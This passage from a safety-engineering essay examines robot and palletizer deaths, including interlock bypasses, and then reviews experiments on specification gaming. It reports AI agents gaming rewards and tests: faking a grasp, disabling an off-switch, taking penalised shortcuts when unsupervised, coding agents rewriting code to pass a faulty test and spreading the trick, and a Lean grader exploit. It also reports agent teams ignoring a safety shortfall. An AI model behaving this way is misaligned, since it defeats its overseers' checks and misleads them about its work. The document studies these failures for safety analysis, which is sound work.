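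The abstract does not describe any safeguard around the individual pods or establish whether the worker watched from inside the fence. The accident is most likely a case of a missing variable, since the robot apparently had no information about the worker's position. If somebody had overridden the gate switch so that the worker could watch from inside, the cell was also in a mode that the constraint did not cover. In the restart analysis's terms, the command to run went on too long, though it may have been safe when the operator gave it.

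Several other reports describe people who restarted a machine without knowing that somebody was inside, or who relied on a stop that did not last. SAFTENG's *Relied on Robot Cage Door Interlock* covers the death of an 18-year-old in December 2024. Sensors at the entrance stopped the robot when he went in to clean a sensor, but they did not prevent a coworker from resetting the machine at the control panel while he was still inside.

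In 2016 Regina Elsea, 20, died at an Alabama car-parts plant after entering a stopped robotic station to clear a sensor fault. Claims Journal's *OSHA Cites Alabama Plant for Hazards After Robotic Machine Kills Woman* (2016) reports that OSHA cited her employer, Ajin, for having no procedures to prevent machinery from starting during maintenance. Three coworkers had gone in with her, according to Safety News Alert, and a judge later affirmed a $1.3 million fine. Safety News Alert also describes a plant where managers had bypassed both the cage interlocks and lockout, and where employees said they had learned at work how to do the same. The safety constraint was still part of that plant's design, but it no longer controlled the robots.

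### Ways round the gate

On June 25, 2020, a worker at a dairy tried to clear a jam or adjust a gate or sensor in a machine that stacked cases on pallets. He entered through a gap between the safety gate and the machine's frame, bypassing the interlock that would have stopped the equipment if he had opened the gate. A panel moved back to its home position and crushed him, according to the OSHA abstract in The Machine Record's *Employee Is Caught And Killed In Dairy Palletizer Equipment*. The machine was a chain palletizer, not a robot arm, so the case is better evidence about interlocks than about robots.

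Because the worker bypassed the interlock, the gate stayed closed and the interlock's condition remained satisfied. The controller had no other information that would have made it stop. This is another missing variable, which the company could have added with a sensor that detects people inside. It could also have made the hazardous state harder to reach by closing the gap.

The same thing had happened at least once before. OSHA's *Employee killed when crushed by pallet lift* records a death at a soft-drink plant in March 1996. The worker entered a palletizer through an opening that had no interlock, although all the other gates had one. While he cleared a jam, the computer tried to reset its cycle and the pallet lift came down. CDC's *Worker Dies After Being Crushed By A Soft Drink Palletizer Lift* recommends that employees enter such areas only through interlocked doors or gates, which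 would help only if they have no easier way in.

In two of the four early deaths in Japan that Sanderson and colleagues collected, the victim had climbed over something to reach a running robot. One was a repairman who climbed a safety fence, and the other was a worker who crossed a conveyor to remove a defective part. The repairman was probably Kenji Urada, whose death in 1981 is discussed in Hackaday's *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (2026). Opening the fence would have cut the robot's power. In the third case, a worker restarted a robot before getting clear of it. In the fourth, a worker started a welding robot while a colleague was still within its range.

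A fence does not protect a worker inside it who is controlling the robot. In August 1994, a worker was adjusting a wheel-machining unit while holding the robot's controls. OSHA's *Employee crushed to death by activated robot* records that he apparently activated the robot as he bent over to check the settings, and it came into the unit and crushed him against the wheel. A limit that only stops automatic motion when the gate opens would not constrain a person controlling the robot by hand, so the label for this accident is "controller outside the constraint".

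A robot in an adjacent cell can also be a hazard. Michigan State University's *Case 404* describes a maintenance technician who died on a welding line where robots passed parts between cells through sliding doors that were interlocked with each other. She was troubleshooting when she became trapped between two parts. Analyzing only one cell's robots would not have been enough in such a layout, because a robot in the next cell could reach through the boundary.

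### Sensors that let a machine resume

The driverless forklift that killed a worker at a water bottling company in 2015 had a safeguard close to an automatic separation rule. According to *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety of New Types*, by Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues, the forklift sounded an alarm and stopped when its sensors detected an object or person in its path. It stayed still until the obstruction was gone, then resumed by itself unless somebody had pressed the emergency stop.

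Investigators believe that a 45-year-old worker heard the alarm and tried to pull away a piece of plastic stuck to the forks. He was probably bending or kneeling under the raised forks, outside the area the sensors covered. Once he removed the plastic, the vehicle resumed and the forks came down on him. The vehicle satisfied the separation rule because the path ahead was clear. The boundary was misplaced because it followed the vehicle's path and left out the space below the forks. If no sensor could detect a person there, the system also lacked a variable for whether that space was occupied.

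The worker's repair had removed the condition that was keeping the machine still. A 1987 injury at a sugar plant happened in a similar way. OSHA's *Employee injured when palletizer actuates unexpectedly* describes a worker who entered a palletizer to clear a jam and moved a misaligned bag that had apparently been blocking a light-beam safety device. With the beam clear, the machine started. ISHN's *Friskier robots can be riskier robots* describes another worker who tripped an electric eye while freeing a jammed robot arm. Opening that cell's gates switched the machinery off but did not lock it out.

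A fault in a safeguard can produce the same result. Michigan State University describes a die-casting cell whose safety key system was not working properly. The gate was supposed to open only after workers removed a key from the robot's control panel, but it opened without this step and had no interlock of its own, so the robot stayed in automatic mode. When a worker cleaned the sensors and handled a connector, the arm moved forward and fatally struck him. This violated the physical rule that the robot must not run with the gate open. The control system used the key to determine the gate's position, so its information was wrong.

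### What the counts include

The case reports are not a random sample, so they cannot show how common each pattern is. The available counts cover more accidents but give less detail about each one.

Layne searched the narratives in a US census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot", "cobot" and "driverless", then read the matches to confirm that a robot was involved. The search identified 41 deaths between 1992 and 2017. In 32 of them (78%), the narrative described direct contact with a robot moving under its own power. Maintenance was mentioned in 24 (58.5%). Layne could identify the type of maintenance in 17 of these, of which 12 involved unjamming, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. The census's own code for people caught in running machinery during maintenance or cleaning covers only 11 deaths, so a search by code alone would have missed many of the maintenance deaths.

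Layne treats the figures from the narratives as lower bounds. Only 24.4% of the narratives mention a robotic cell, cage or curtain, but the other robots may have had one too. The share that mention maintenance rose from 42.1% in 1992–2004 to 72.7% in 2005–2017, but the share that identify the type of robot also rose, from 52.6% to 90.9%. Better reporting could therefore explain much or all of the apparent increase in maintenance. The search probably also missed some deaths. For example, a narrative that called a machine a palletizer would match only if it also contained "lifting arm" or another keyword.

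*Robot-related injuries in the workplace* covers 77 severe accidents and includes more cases that people survived. The 54 accidents with stationary robots caused 66 injuries, mainly finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. The 23 with mobile robots caused 27 injuries, mainly fractures of the legs and feet. The study recommends guards and collision-avoidance systems that detect individual extremities. A separation rule that only keeps the robot away from a worker's torso may still allow the gripper to close on a hand.

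The largest count covers much milder injuries. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot‐Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, started with 2,399 insurance claims that matched a list of keywords. Three reviewers read each one and identified 1,076 as related to robots. In 85% of these, the worker needed only medical care or was off work for no more than seven days. Contact with objects and equipment accounted for 57.9% of the claims, overexertion for 20.6%, and falls, slips and trips for 10.6%.

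The contact claims include more than robots hitting people. In 165 of the 623, the worker struck against an object, which could mean bumping into a stationary robot. Workers were struck by something in 301 claims and caught in or compressed by something in 144. These two groups make up 41% of all claims, and some of them may involve a dropped part or another machine. The robot was unpowered in 202 claims, or 28% of those where the reviewers could tell, and no limit on its motion would have prevented those injuries.

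The overexertion claims include strained muscles from lifting robot components and back pain from repeatedly loading parts. These resemble accumulating harm, the one kind of missed hazard not found in the case reports above. Each lift may be acceptable by itself, and the robot's record contains nothing about the worker's back. The median overexertion claim cost $885 and the median fall claim $767, both more than the $508 median for contact. The averages differ more, but a few claims skew them. Six cases of permanent total disability account for about half of the $8.3 million total.

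Suresh and colleagues also classify 75.7% of the claims as involving collaborative applications, but this figure does not establish how often the designers intended people and robots to share a space. The category includes assembly, material handling, inspection and welding, and the claims go back to 2001. For 54.8% of the claims, the reviewers could not tell whether the robot was in a cage.

Layne found six robot deaths in Ohio between 1992 and 2017, but only one of the Ohio claims from 2001 to 2020 involved death benefits. The figures cover different periods, so they do not contradict each other. However, the claims data may underrepresent the plants where fatal accidents are most likely. Many very large employers insure themselves and are absent from the Ohio data, while employers with more than 100 workers accounted for at least 70.7% of the deaths Layne counted nationally.

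Sanderson and colleagues cite two older studies of robot accidents. In an analysis of 18 accidents in Japan, unauthorized entry into the robot's range was an important factor. In Carlsson's study of 36 injuries in Sweden, 15 happened during repair, programming or setup, which supports OSHA's point that many accidents happen outside normal operation, but 14 happened during normal operation.

### Would a rule that detects people have prevented them?

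A defender of geometric constraints can point out that 78% of the deaths in Layne's study involved contact with a moving robot. A rule that made every robot stop before it came within a safe distance of a person, in every mode and whether the gate was open or closed, would have prevented most of these deaths if it worked. In case after case, the missing variable was a person's position, which is a geometric quantity, so accidents of this kind are not evidence that geometry cannot express the hazard.

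A system safety engineer can reply that at least 58.5% of the deaths involved maintenance, when people have to enter the area that the fence normally keeps them out of. Layne does not give the overlap between the two figures, but with 41 deaths in all, at least 32 + 24 − 41 = 15 involved both maintenance and contact with a robot moving under its own power. The number could be as high as 24. Maintenance was therefore recorded in between 47% and 75% of the contact deaths, so both sides are largely describing the same accidents.

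They disagree about what would have kept the rule in force. The always-active rule in the defender's argument demands much more than the fence and gate switch most of these cells relied on. In the cases above, it would have needed to do the following.

| Case | What the rule would have needed to do |
|---|---|
| Ford, 1979 | Detect a worker inside a storage system, with the vehicle approaching from behind. |
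| Die casting, 1984 | Protect people from the rear of the robot as well as the gripper. |
| Driverless forklift, 2015 | Monitor the space under the raised forks as well as the path ahead. |
| Test cycle, 2018 | Let the robots run while a worker watched, then stop one as soon as the worker stepped into its pod. |
| Closed door, 2019 | Detect a person inside the machine even though the door was closed. |
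| Dairy, 2020 | Control a moving panel in a machine without a robot arm. |
| Goseong, 2026 | Distinguish a worker tidying a pallet from the products on it. |

Scanners or cameras might well have saved several of these people, but somebody would have had to realise that the rule must cover the back of the robot, the space under the forks and the test cycle. The forklift case is the most instructive because its designers installed automatic detection but left out the place where the worker was kneeling. If they had asked in a hazard analysis why a person would approach a stopped forklift, they might have identified that place, since the alarm itself gave people a reason to go there.

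The rule would also have to remain active during maintenance, which is difficult because a technician may need to watch a robot move to find a fault, as in the 2018 case. A rule that stops the robot whenever someone is near would prevent the repair, which would give people a reason to switch the rule off. A slow mode that keeps a smaller distance might solve this. Jobs such as clearing a jam or cleaning a sensor do not usually need the robot to move, so lockout can protect the people who do them.

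Stopping a robot is not always enough. In the 1984 accident, the robot had already stalled but kept pressing on the operator's chest. Coworkers tried several times to move it with one teach pendant, without success, before the manager freed him with another. A constraint that only forbids the robot to come too close doesn't help once it has trapped someone. Sanderson and colleagues suggested software that reverses the motion when the robot meets an obstruction, and noted that one manufacturer had developed such a system.

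The defender's argument does not apply to the Ohio claims for overexertion and falls, and it applies only partly to erratic motion, which OSHA includes among typical robot accidents. If a fault keeps an arm from following its commands, a filter that adjusts those commands may not stop it, but a separate circuit that cuts power to the motors could.

### What accident records leave open

None of the American counts measures risk, because nobody recorded how many hours people spent near robots or what they were doing. The deaths in Layne's study were spread fairly evenly over the 26 years, while yearly robot installations worldwide rose from about 50,000 to 400,000. OSHA cites an estimate of more than 2 million robots in workplaces worldwide by the end of 2018. Deaths per robot may therefore have fallen, but a fall would not show whether an hour inside a cell had become safer. Sanderson and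 colleagues quote an early rate of one accident for every 40 robots in Sweden in 1977, but it does not account for exposure by task either.

Missing exposure data also make the share of deaths during maintenance harder to interpret. If a fence worked perfectly during production, every death would happen when someone was inside it for another reason, even if such entries were very safe. A high share of maintenance deaths may therefore partly reflect how well fences work the rest of the time. The share still shows where the remaining deaths occur, which helps in deciding what to fix next.

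The Ohio claims fell by 51% between 2001 and 2020. Suresh and colleagues suggest that new robot standards may have contributed, which is plausible. But they could not calculate rates because they lacked reliable employee counts for all employers, so a drop in the number of workers at the insured plants could also explain the decline.

Short narratives make it hard to tell why a safeguard did not help. The Ohio descriptions are one to three sentences long, and OSHA's abstract of the 2019 injury is hardly longer. The selection of accidents can also be odd. OSHA's *Accident Search Results* for the keyword "Robot" list 20 accidents from 2019 to 2024, including a death from natural causes and a finger amputation during the removal of a tyre from its rim.

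Hindsight is also a problem. The pinch point seems obvious once an investigator knows that the pole pinned the operator, but the plant's management had not recognised it beforehand. The label "missing variable" is particularly easy to apply after an accident, because most programmed robots had no information about people, so almost any collision fits. Identifying the relevant variable before an accident would be more impressive.

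In hindsight, a design problem can also look like one person's mistake. Sanderson and colleagues wrote that the major factor in the 1984 death may have been the operator's behaviour, since he had recently completed a course that warned against entering while the robot was running. That is a reasonable reading of part of the evidence, but CDC's *Fatal Accident Summary Report* also notes that fellow workers had seen him inside the running cell before. The barrier had two gaps, and the air hose was long enough to reach the floor anywhere inside. A supervisor who knew about these visits could have asked why he kept going in, and changed the cleaning routine or closed the gaps. After the accident, the company replaced the rails with a fence that covered the gaps.

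The accidents provide almost no direct evidence about learned controllers. Layne judged that most of the 41 deaths involved traditional industrial robots, and the Ohio claims data end in 2020.

Future accident records may not be much more informative. Suresh and colleagues suggest that injury reports include the robot's model number, which would help investigators compare accidents. But the model number would not identify the policy controlling the robot, because two arms of the same model can run different networks and a software update can change how an arm moves.

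## Experiments in which agents met the specification and still failed

Accident reports rarely include exactly what a machine's designers specified. In an experiment, researchers write the objective and constraints themselves, so they can check whether a learning agent satisfied them and whether it behaved as they wanted. A specification failure occurs when the agent satisfies the written objective or constraint but not what its designers intended.

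It helps to distinguish faulty objectives from faulty constraints because they need different repairs. Most of the researchers set out to provoke failures, so their percentages show which failures are possible but don't measure how often they happen in use.

### Three well-known cases

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people take the aim to be finishing the race quickly, but the agent's reward was the game's score, which goes up when the boat hits targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, yet on average it scored 20% higher than human players.

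A forbidden set could have ruled out contact with other boats, but the agent might then have circled without touching any. The designers could also have forbidden the lagoon once they had seen what happened there. But the failure is that the boat never gets any further, even though no single position is wrong, and a constraint can express this only if the record includes progress over time.

In the second case, the reward was learned from human judgements instead of written by hand. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues had people compare pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour. A network learned a reward function that explained people's choices, the agent trained on that reward, and people then compared new clips. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900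 such choices, which took less than an hour of a person's time.

On a grasping task, however, the robot put its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. This met the objective, which was in effect to look successful to a person watching the video. A rule against blocking the camera's view would have prevented this, but someone would have had to anticipate the trick. A forbidden set learned from the same people's labels of the same video would probably have had the same fault as the reward. The researchers instead added thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

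In the third case, Popov and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated arm to stack one Lego brick on another. Stacking is hard to discover by chance, so they also rewarded partial steps, such as raising the first brick at least 3 cm above the table. One version they tried while designing these rewards measured the brick from the wrong reference point, and the agent flipped the brick over. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, describe the reward as the height of the brick's bottom face, which rises when the brick is turned upside down.

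A forbidden set would have worked against the flip. The designers could have used a purely geometric condition to exclude every state in which the bottom face is above the top face, but that would not have made the agent stack anything. In another of Popov and colleagues' failures, the agent held the brick and never stacked it, because it would have lost the reward for grasping before it earned the one for stacking. A forbidden set would not have addressed this failure, because holding a brick is not a state that needs to be forbidden.

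Krakovna and colleagues had collected around 60 examples of this kind by 2020. These examples cannot give a failure rate, because nobody counted the projects in which the reward worked. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) describes the behaviour in such examples as unintended but typically benign. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a clever loophole is even a good sign for somebody who only wants to test a learning algorithm.

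### Gridworlds with a hidden score

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) tests for this kind of failure under controlled conditions, using agents that move around grids of at most 10 by 10 cells. Each grid has a reward function, which provides the agent's reward, and a performance function, which is hidden from the agent and measures what the designers want. If the two functions differ, a high reward with a low performance score is a specification failure by construction.

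"AI Safety Gridworlds" reports results for two standard algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, each trained for a million steps on each grid with 20 random seeds. The worst quarter of the runs was dropped, so the results describe agents that had learned reasonably well. On the five grids in the table, the reward left out something the designers wanted.

| Grid | What the agents learned | What a forbidden set would need to contain |
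|---|---|---|
| Boat race | To step back and forth on one rewarded tile instead of going round the track | No single cell, since the record would need the direction of travel over time |
| Tomato watering | To stand in a "bucket" cell that makes every tomato look watered | The bucket cell |
| Side effects | To push a box where they could not move it back | Box positions against a wall or in a corner |
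| Absent supervisor | To take a shortcut over a penalised tile when no supervisor was there to penalise it | That tile, with or without a supervisor |
| Off-switch | With A2C only, to press a button that disables their own interruption | The button's cell |

A short list of forbidden cells would have fixed four of the five, which supports using forbidden sets. However, Leike and colleagues knew which cells to list because they had built the traps. They consider listing all such constraints for a real task labour-intensive and brittle, and they wanted algorithms that avoid these failures without a list for each grid.

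Leike and colleagues defend judging an agent by a score it cannot see as fair, since the reward never fully captures real designers' intentions either. They also argue that a faulty reward is worse than most other problems because it does not correct itself. An agent that walks into lava loses reward, so training discourages it from doing so, but nothing in training pushes an agent to repair the reward it is maximising.

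The specification was correct in another grid, where a robot had to cross an island without touching the water, which would break it. At every step, the robot received its exact distance from the nearest water. Both algorithms learned to reach the goal, but only after stepping into the water more than 100 times. Neither had a mechanism for using the distance. A shield could have prevented this failure of enforcement.

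### Faulty rewards and more capable agents

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested whether more capable agents do what designers want more reliably. They used four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting distancing rules in an epidemic, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and playing an Atari game. They wrote nine faulty rewards, each paired with a "true" reward on which the agents did not train. Some of the faulty rewards gave the right factors the wrong weights, others measured the wrong thing, and one measured traffic speed only near a merge. For each faulty reward, they trained networks of many sizes, the largest 100 to 10,000 times the size of the smallest.

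With five of the nine rewards, the true reward fell as the networks grew, and in four of these five it fell abruptly at a certain size. With the remaining four rewards, it did not fall. One of these rewarded an Atari pilot for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks flew better and passed more checkpoints, so the true reward, the game score, also rose.

The clearest failure involved cars merging onto a highway. The designers wanted short journeys, but they rewarded the average speed of the traffic. Smaller networks let their car merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped their car on the ramp. This raised the average speed, because far more cars were on the highway than on the ramp, but it left the people in the stopped car stuck.

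Adding a forbidden set would not have helped. If the designers had required a minimum distance between cars and enforced it with a barrier filter, the filter would have let the car stay parked on the ramp, because a parked car keeps its distance better than one that merges. Forbidden sets are limited in this way generally, since an agent that does nothing will often satisfy them. The equivalent in the warehouse is hazard H-4, an idle cell.

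The behavior of small networks was a poor guide to what larger ones would do. The true and written rewards were also correlated in most of the tasks, so checking the correlation would not have revealed the problem. Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad policies by comparing each policy's actions with those of a trusted smaller network. Each detector scored below 60% on at least one task, where 50% is chance.

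Whether one of the five failures counts as a failure depends on whose interests matter. The written reward for the insulin task was the patient's health risk, and the "true" reward was the cost of treatment. Larger networks reduced the risk but used more insulin. At Pan and colleagues' prices, $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, the extra insulin costs more than it saves if avoiding one visit takes more than about 4,200 units. Many patients would still prefer the extra insulin. An analyst using STPA would have to settle that question with the stakeholders at the start, when they list the losses.

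### Language models and a faulty test

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) observes that when large models fail in this way, they learn to look good under evaluation without doing what their developers want, and that the failures rarely look like total collapse. How much of this behavior researchers measure can depend on small details of the set-up.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) gave coding agents programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so correct code failed it. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the test. The instructions forbade writing code to pass the faulty test, but 7% of agents based on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna cheated this way when they worked alone.

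Single agents cheated more often when Vaid added one sentence to their instructions, saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted. With the sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 in a group without it. The sentence described how the system worked, and the instructions still banned cheating.

These agents broke a written ban, so they did not satisfy the whole specification. But the system checked only whether code passed the tests and did not enforce the ban. Unlike an interlock, a safety rule that exists only in a model's instructions does not prevent the model from breaking it.

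### Constraints that measure the wrong thing

A good constraint can make a faulty objective harmless, so failures of the constraint itself are more worrying. Safe reinforcement learning usually limits total cost, which can be the same for one long violation and many short ones. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, propose a measure that distinguishes the two, called expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC).

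For each training episode τ, let d(τ) be the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps and l(τ) the length of the episode. For a batch D of episodes collected together,

MCC(D) = max over τ in D of d(τ)/l(τ)

EMCC is the average of MCC over many batches. Eckel and colleagues calculate it separately for each third of training and average only the highest values. In a 50-step episode with 10 unsafe steps, the ratio of the longest unsafe run to episode length is 0.2 if the unsafe steps are consecutive and 0.02 if no two are adjacent, although the total cost is 10 in both cases.

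They tested five algorithms on tasks that included Circle2D, in which an agent tries to get close to a point inside a forbidden circle. The results below are from the hardest level, for three of the algorithms, including WCSAC, which limits the average cost of the worst episodes.

| | CPO | WCSAC | TRPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost rate (average per step of training) | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
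| EMCC in the last third of training | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| Mean cost of the final policy (limit 5) | 8.28 | 0.01 | 9.00 |

CPO and WCSAC had the same cost rate, but WCSAC's worst violations late in training lasted much longer, which would matter for a robot learning in a real building. However, WCSAC's final policy almost never entered the circle, while CPO's exceeded the limit. TRPO-Lagrangian had the lowest EMCC of the three because it had settled on a short path through the forbidden region. Eckel and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend reading EMCC together with the cost curve. They used only three seeds per task, so small differences mean little.

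EMCC also measures duration, which is only one part of severity. Suppose one arm brushes against a padded guard for 20 consecutive steps out of 1,000, and another strikes a person's head in a single step. If each unsafe step has a cost of 1, the ratio is 0.02 for the first arm and 0.001 for the second. Eckel and colleagues rightly object that conventional totals treat rare severe events like frequent mild ones, but to fix this fully, a designer has to give a blow to the head a higher cost or its own limit.

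### A filter that protects only the hand

*Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, June 2026) tested a safety filter for vision-language-action models, networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output movements of a robot's hand. The filter represents the hand and each object as an ellipsoid. It uses a barrier condition to keep the hand's ellipsoid separate from every other ellipsoid except that of the object the robot is reaching for. The filter infers which object that is from the network's internal activity.

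Each simulated episode had an obstacle that sat close to the target, sat in the robot's path, or moved to get in the way. The researchers compared the filter with no filter and with a filter that received the obstacle's exact position at the start and never updated it. The collision rates below are averages over four groups of tasks.

| | No filter | Position fixed at the start | Position updated at every step |
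|---|---|---|---|
| Still obstacles | 82% | 21% | 27% |
| Moving obstacles | 76% | 71% | 27% |

When the obstacles moved, the fixed filter was out of date and hardly better than no filter. The updated filter did far better, but the robot still hit something in about a quarter of episodes.

Some collisions happen because the filter covers the robot's hand but not the rest of its arm. The elbow can knock over a vase while the hand is 30 cm away from it, and the filter's inequality holds throughout. Park and colleagues report occasional collisions of the elbow and upper arm but do not count them separately. Errors in locating and tracking objects cause other collisions.

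Adding the elbow to the model would only partly fix the problem, because the filter can't directly control the elbow. The network outputs only the hand's movement, and a separate controller then computes the joint movements that produce it. The filter adjusts the hand's command before that controller acts. Park and colleagues suggest either modelling the controller or moving the filter to a lower level.

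The filter can also repeat the policy's mistakes, because its choice of obstacles depends on the policy. It exempts whatever the robot is reaching for, so if the robot reaches for the wrong object, the filter stops treating that object as an obstacle.

Safety filters sometimes fail to enforce a correct constraint. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) trained filters to follow written constraints such as "avoid the wine bottle". In a simulated grasping task, the robot collided with a forbidden object in 76% of episodes without a filter and in 46–56% with one. Filters that received every object's exact position still allowed collisions in 46–48% of episodes, so poor vision cannot fully explain the failures. The filters also reduced the success rate from 100% to between 40% and 62%.

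In these collisions the robot violated the written constraint, so they are not specification failures. They still matter because a designer may prove that a constraint would prevent a hazard and then rely on a learned filter that often lets the robot break it. A barrier filter with correct equations could enforce a distance limit, but Tabbara and colleagues point out that hazards such as spilling a drink or leaving a stack unstable can't naturally be expressed as a distance.

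They therefore tested whether eleven vision-language models could recognise such failures, using 250 images with a failure and 250 without. The best model, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, caught 56.4% of the failures and correctly passed 95.2% of the other images. Five models caught fewer than one failure in ten. Their overall accuracy was still about 50% because they passed nearly every harmless image, so accuracy alone would obscure how many failures they missed.

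### Hazards that arise between agents

Testing one agent alone can miss hazards that appear when several work together. In Vaid's team experiments, coding agents could read a shared record of their teammates' submissions, each labelled accepted or rejected. The table shows the share of agents that cheated, by the number of accepted cheats in the record.

| Accepted cheats in the record | gpt-5.6-luna | gpt-4.1 | gpt-5.6-terra |
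|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 9% | 17% |
| One | 96% | 86% | 58% |
| Three | 100% | 94% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 did not cheat at all. With an accepted cheat in view, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

Catching the cheats did not fully stop the cheating. An AI reviewer that checked the code approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated themselves. Vaid suggests that agents treat a cheat marked as accepted as permission. A rejected cheat may still show them how to pass, since every correct solution failed the test and the cheat was working code that passed it.

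Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the work of six neighbours, and one planted agent in each network always cheated. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Warnings from honest agents reduced the overall cheating rate after three rounds from 30% to 12%. All 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem, so cheating did not always persist. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test.

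Something similar happened without a planted cheater in a swarm of 100 DeepMind agents proving mathematical statements. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that the grader blocked four commands of the proof language Lean. One agent found that a fifth command, which was not blocked, let it redefine the symbols in a theorem so that an unproven conjecture became trivially true. The platform added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents found the trick. According to tbreak, a technology site, the swarm "solved" its remaining 34 problems within 27 minutes.

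The grader's list was an incomplete forbidden set. According to tbreak, about 24% of the agents audited the fake proofs, warned others or filed complaints, but they had no tools to stop the exploit. These agents had the necessary information but not the authority to act on it, like a worker who sees a colleague inside a robot cell but cannot reach the stop button.

How strongly such behaviour spreads is harder to measure outside a controlled experiment. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a case where agents shared exploits on a message board. Agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so reading it may have changed their behaviour less than it seems. Vaid avoids this problem by choosing what each agent sees.

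Agents can also produce a hazard when none of them breaks a rule. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment costs $4,000, discharge costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. The safety goal was to catch at least 95% of cases, and the business goal was to keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less.

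The two goals conflict by design. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis. Catching 95% of the sepsis cases requires treating at least 27 patients, which costs an average of (27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500)/100 = $1,445 per patient. A budget of $1,000 per patient allows at most 14 treatments, so a program that stays within budget would miss at least half the cases.

Srinivasan and colleagues compared a single agent with a team in which a project manager split the work into eight parts for eight coders, all running the same model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model they tested, the team's program detected sepsis cases at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. The gap did not consistently grow with capability, since Mythos Preview had the smallest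 gap on another task.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. A coder responsible for one module might never run the complete program on patient data, and so not learn that the program misses cases. Agents that did notice the problem were more likely than an agent working alone to ignore it, explain it away or leave it to someone else. They add that staying within an assigned task can be sensible, because an agent that takes the initiative outside its task can also be unsafe.

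Several remedies did not reliably fix the problem, including a group chat, having agents review each other's work, and telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety. Naming one coder as safety lead, with the power to change any file, worked for three of the five models. The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead with a safety specification, which the manager wrote before dividing the work. In Leveson's terms, the team then had a controller with a goal for the whole system and the means to pursue it.

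The experiment used the single agent's choice between lives and money as the standard, which is reasonable here but would not always be. It also tested only Claude models. Still, the same model made very different decisions depending on how the work was organised.

### Sorting the cases by the repair they need

These failures also fit the five kinds of missed hazard, though more loosely where only a game or a test score was lost.

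| Case | What was at fault | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Circling boat | Objective | Accumulating harm, in the form of time without progress |
| Apparent grasp | Objective | Wrong sensor reading, with a person as the sensor |
| Flipped brick | Objective | Misplaced boundary |
| Car stopped on the ramp | Objective | Accumulating harm, in the form of waiting time |
| Coding agents and the faulty test | Objective, with an unenforced ban | Controller outside the constraint |
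| One long violation with an acceptable total | Constraint | Accumulating harm |
| Elbow collision | Constraint | Missing variable; controller outside the constraint |
| Lean command missing from the grader's list | Constraint | Misplaced boundary |
| Sepsis team | Division of responsibility | Missing variable for each coder; controller outside the constraint |

Better geometry would fix the flipped-brick failure and half of the elbow problem. Fixing the boat, stopped-car and long-violation failures requires a record of what happened earlier. For the coding agents and the sepsis team, somebody has to decide who checks the finished work and give the checker the power to reject or change it.

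## Trials of hazard analysis on learned controllers

Leveson designed STPA to predict failures, which is much harder than sorting them afterwards. A trial on a learned controller should therefore test whether analysts using STPA find hazards they would otherwise have missed. The best evidence would come from comparing an analysis with what later went wrong. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023), which extends STPA to software that reconfigures itself while running, suggests comparing the causes an analyst identified with the hazards people report over a system's lifetime. Analysts have mostly studied learned controllers on paper or in simulation, so they cannot show how much they overlooked.

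### A delivery drone in the wind

*RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) adapts STPA to reinforcement learning and tries it on a simulated drone that delivers packages in a forest. The drone may fly at up to 15 m/s, must stay at least 0.25 m from obstacles, and must leave the package within 0.5 m of the target.

The analysis starts like any other STPA. The losses are injury or death, property damage, damage to the drone, and a failed mission. The main hazard, H-1, is that the drone comes closer to an obstacle than the minimum separation. The other two hazards are that the drone never reaches its destination and that it cannot recover from an excessive manoeuvre.

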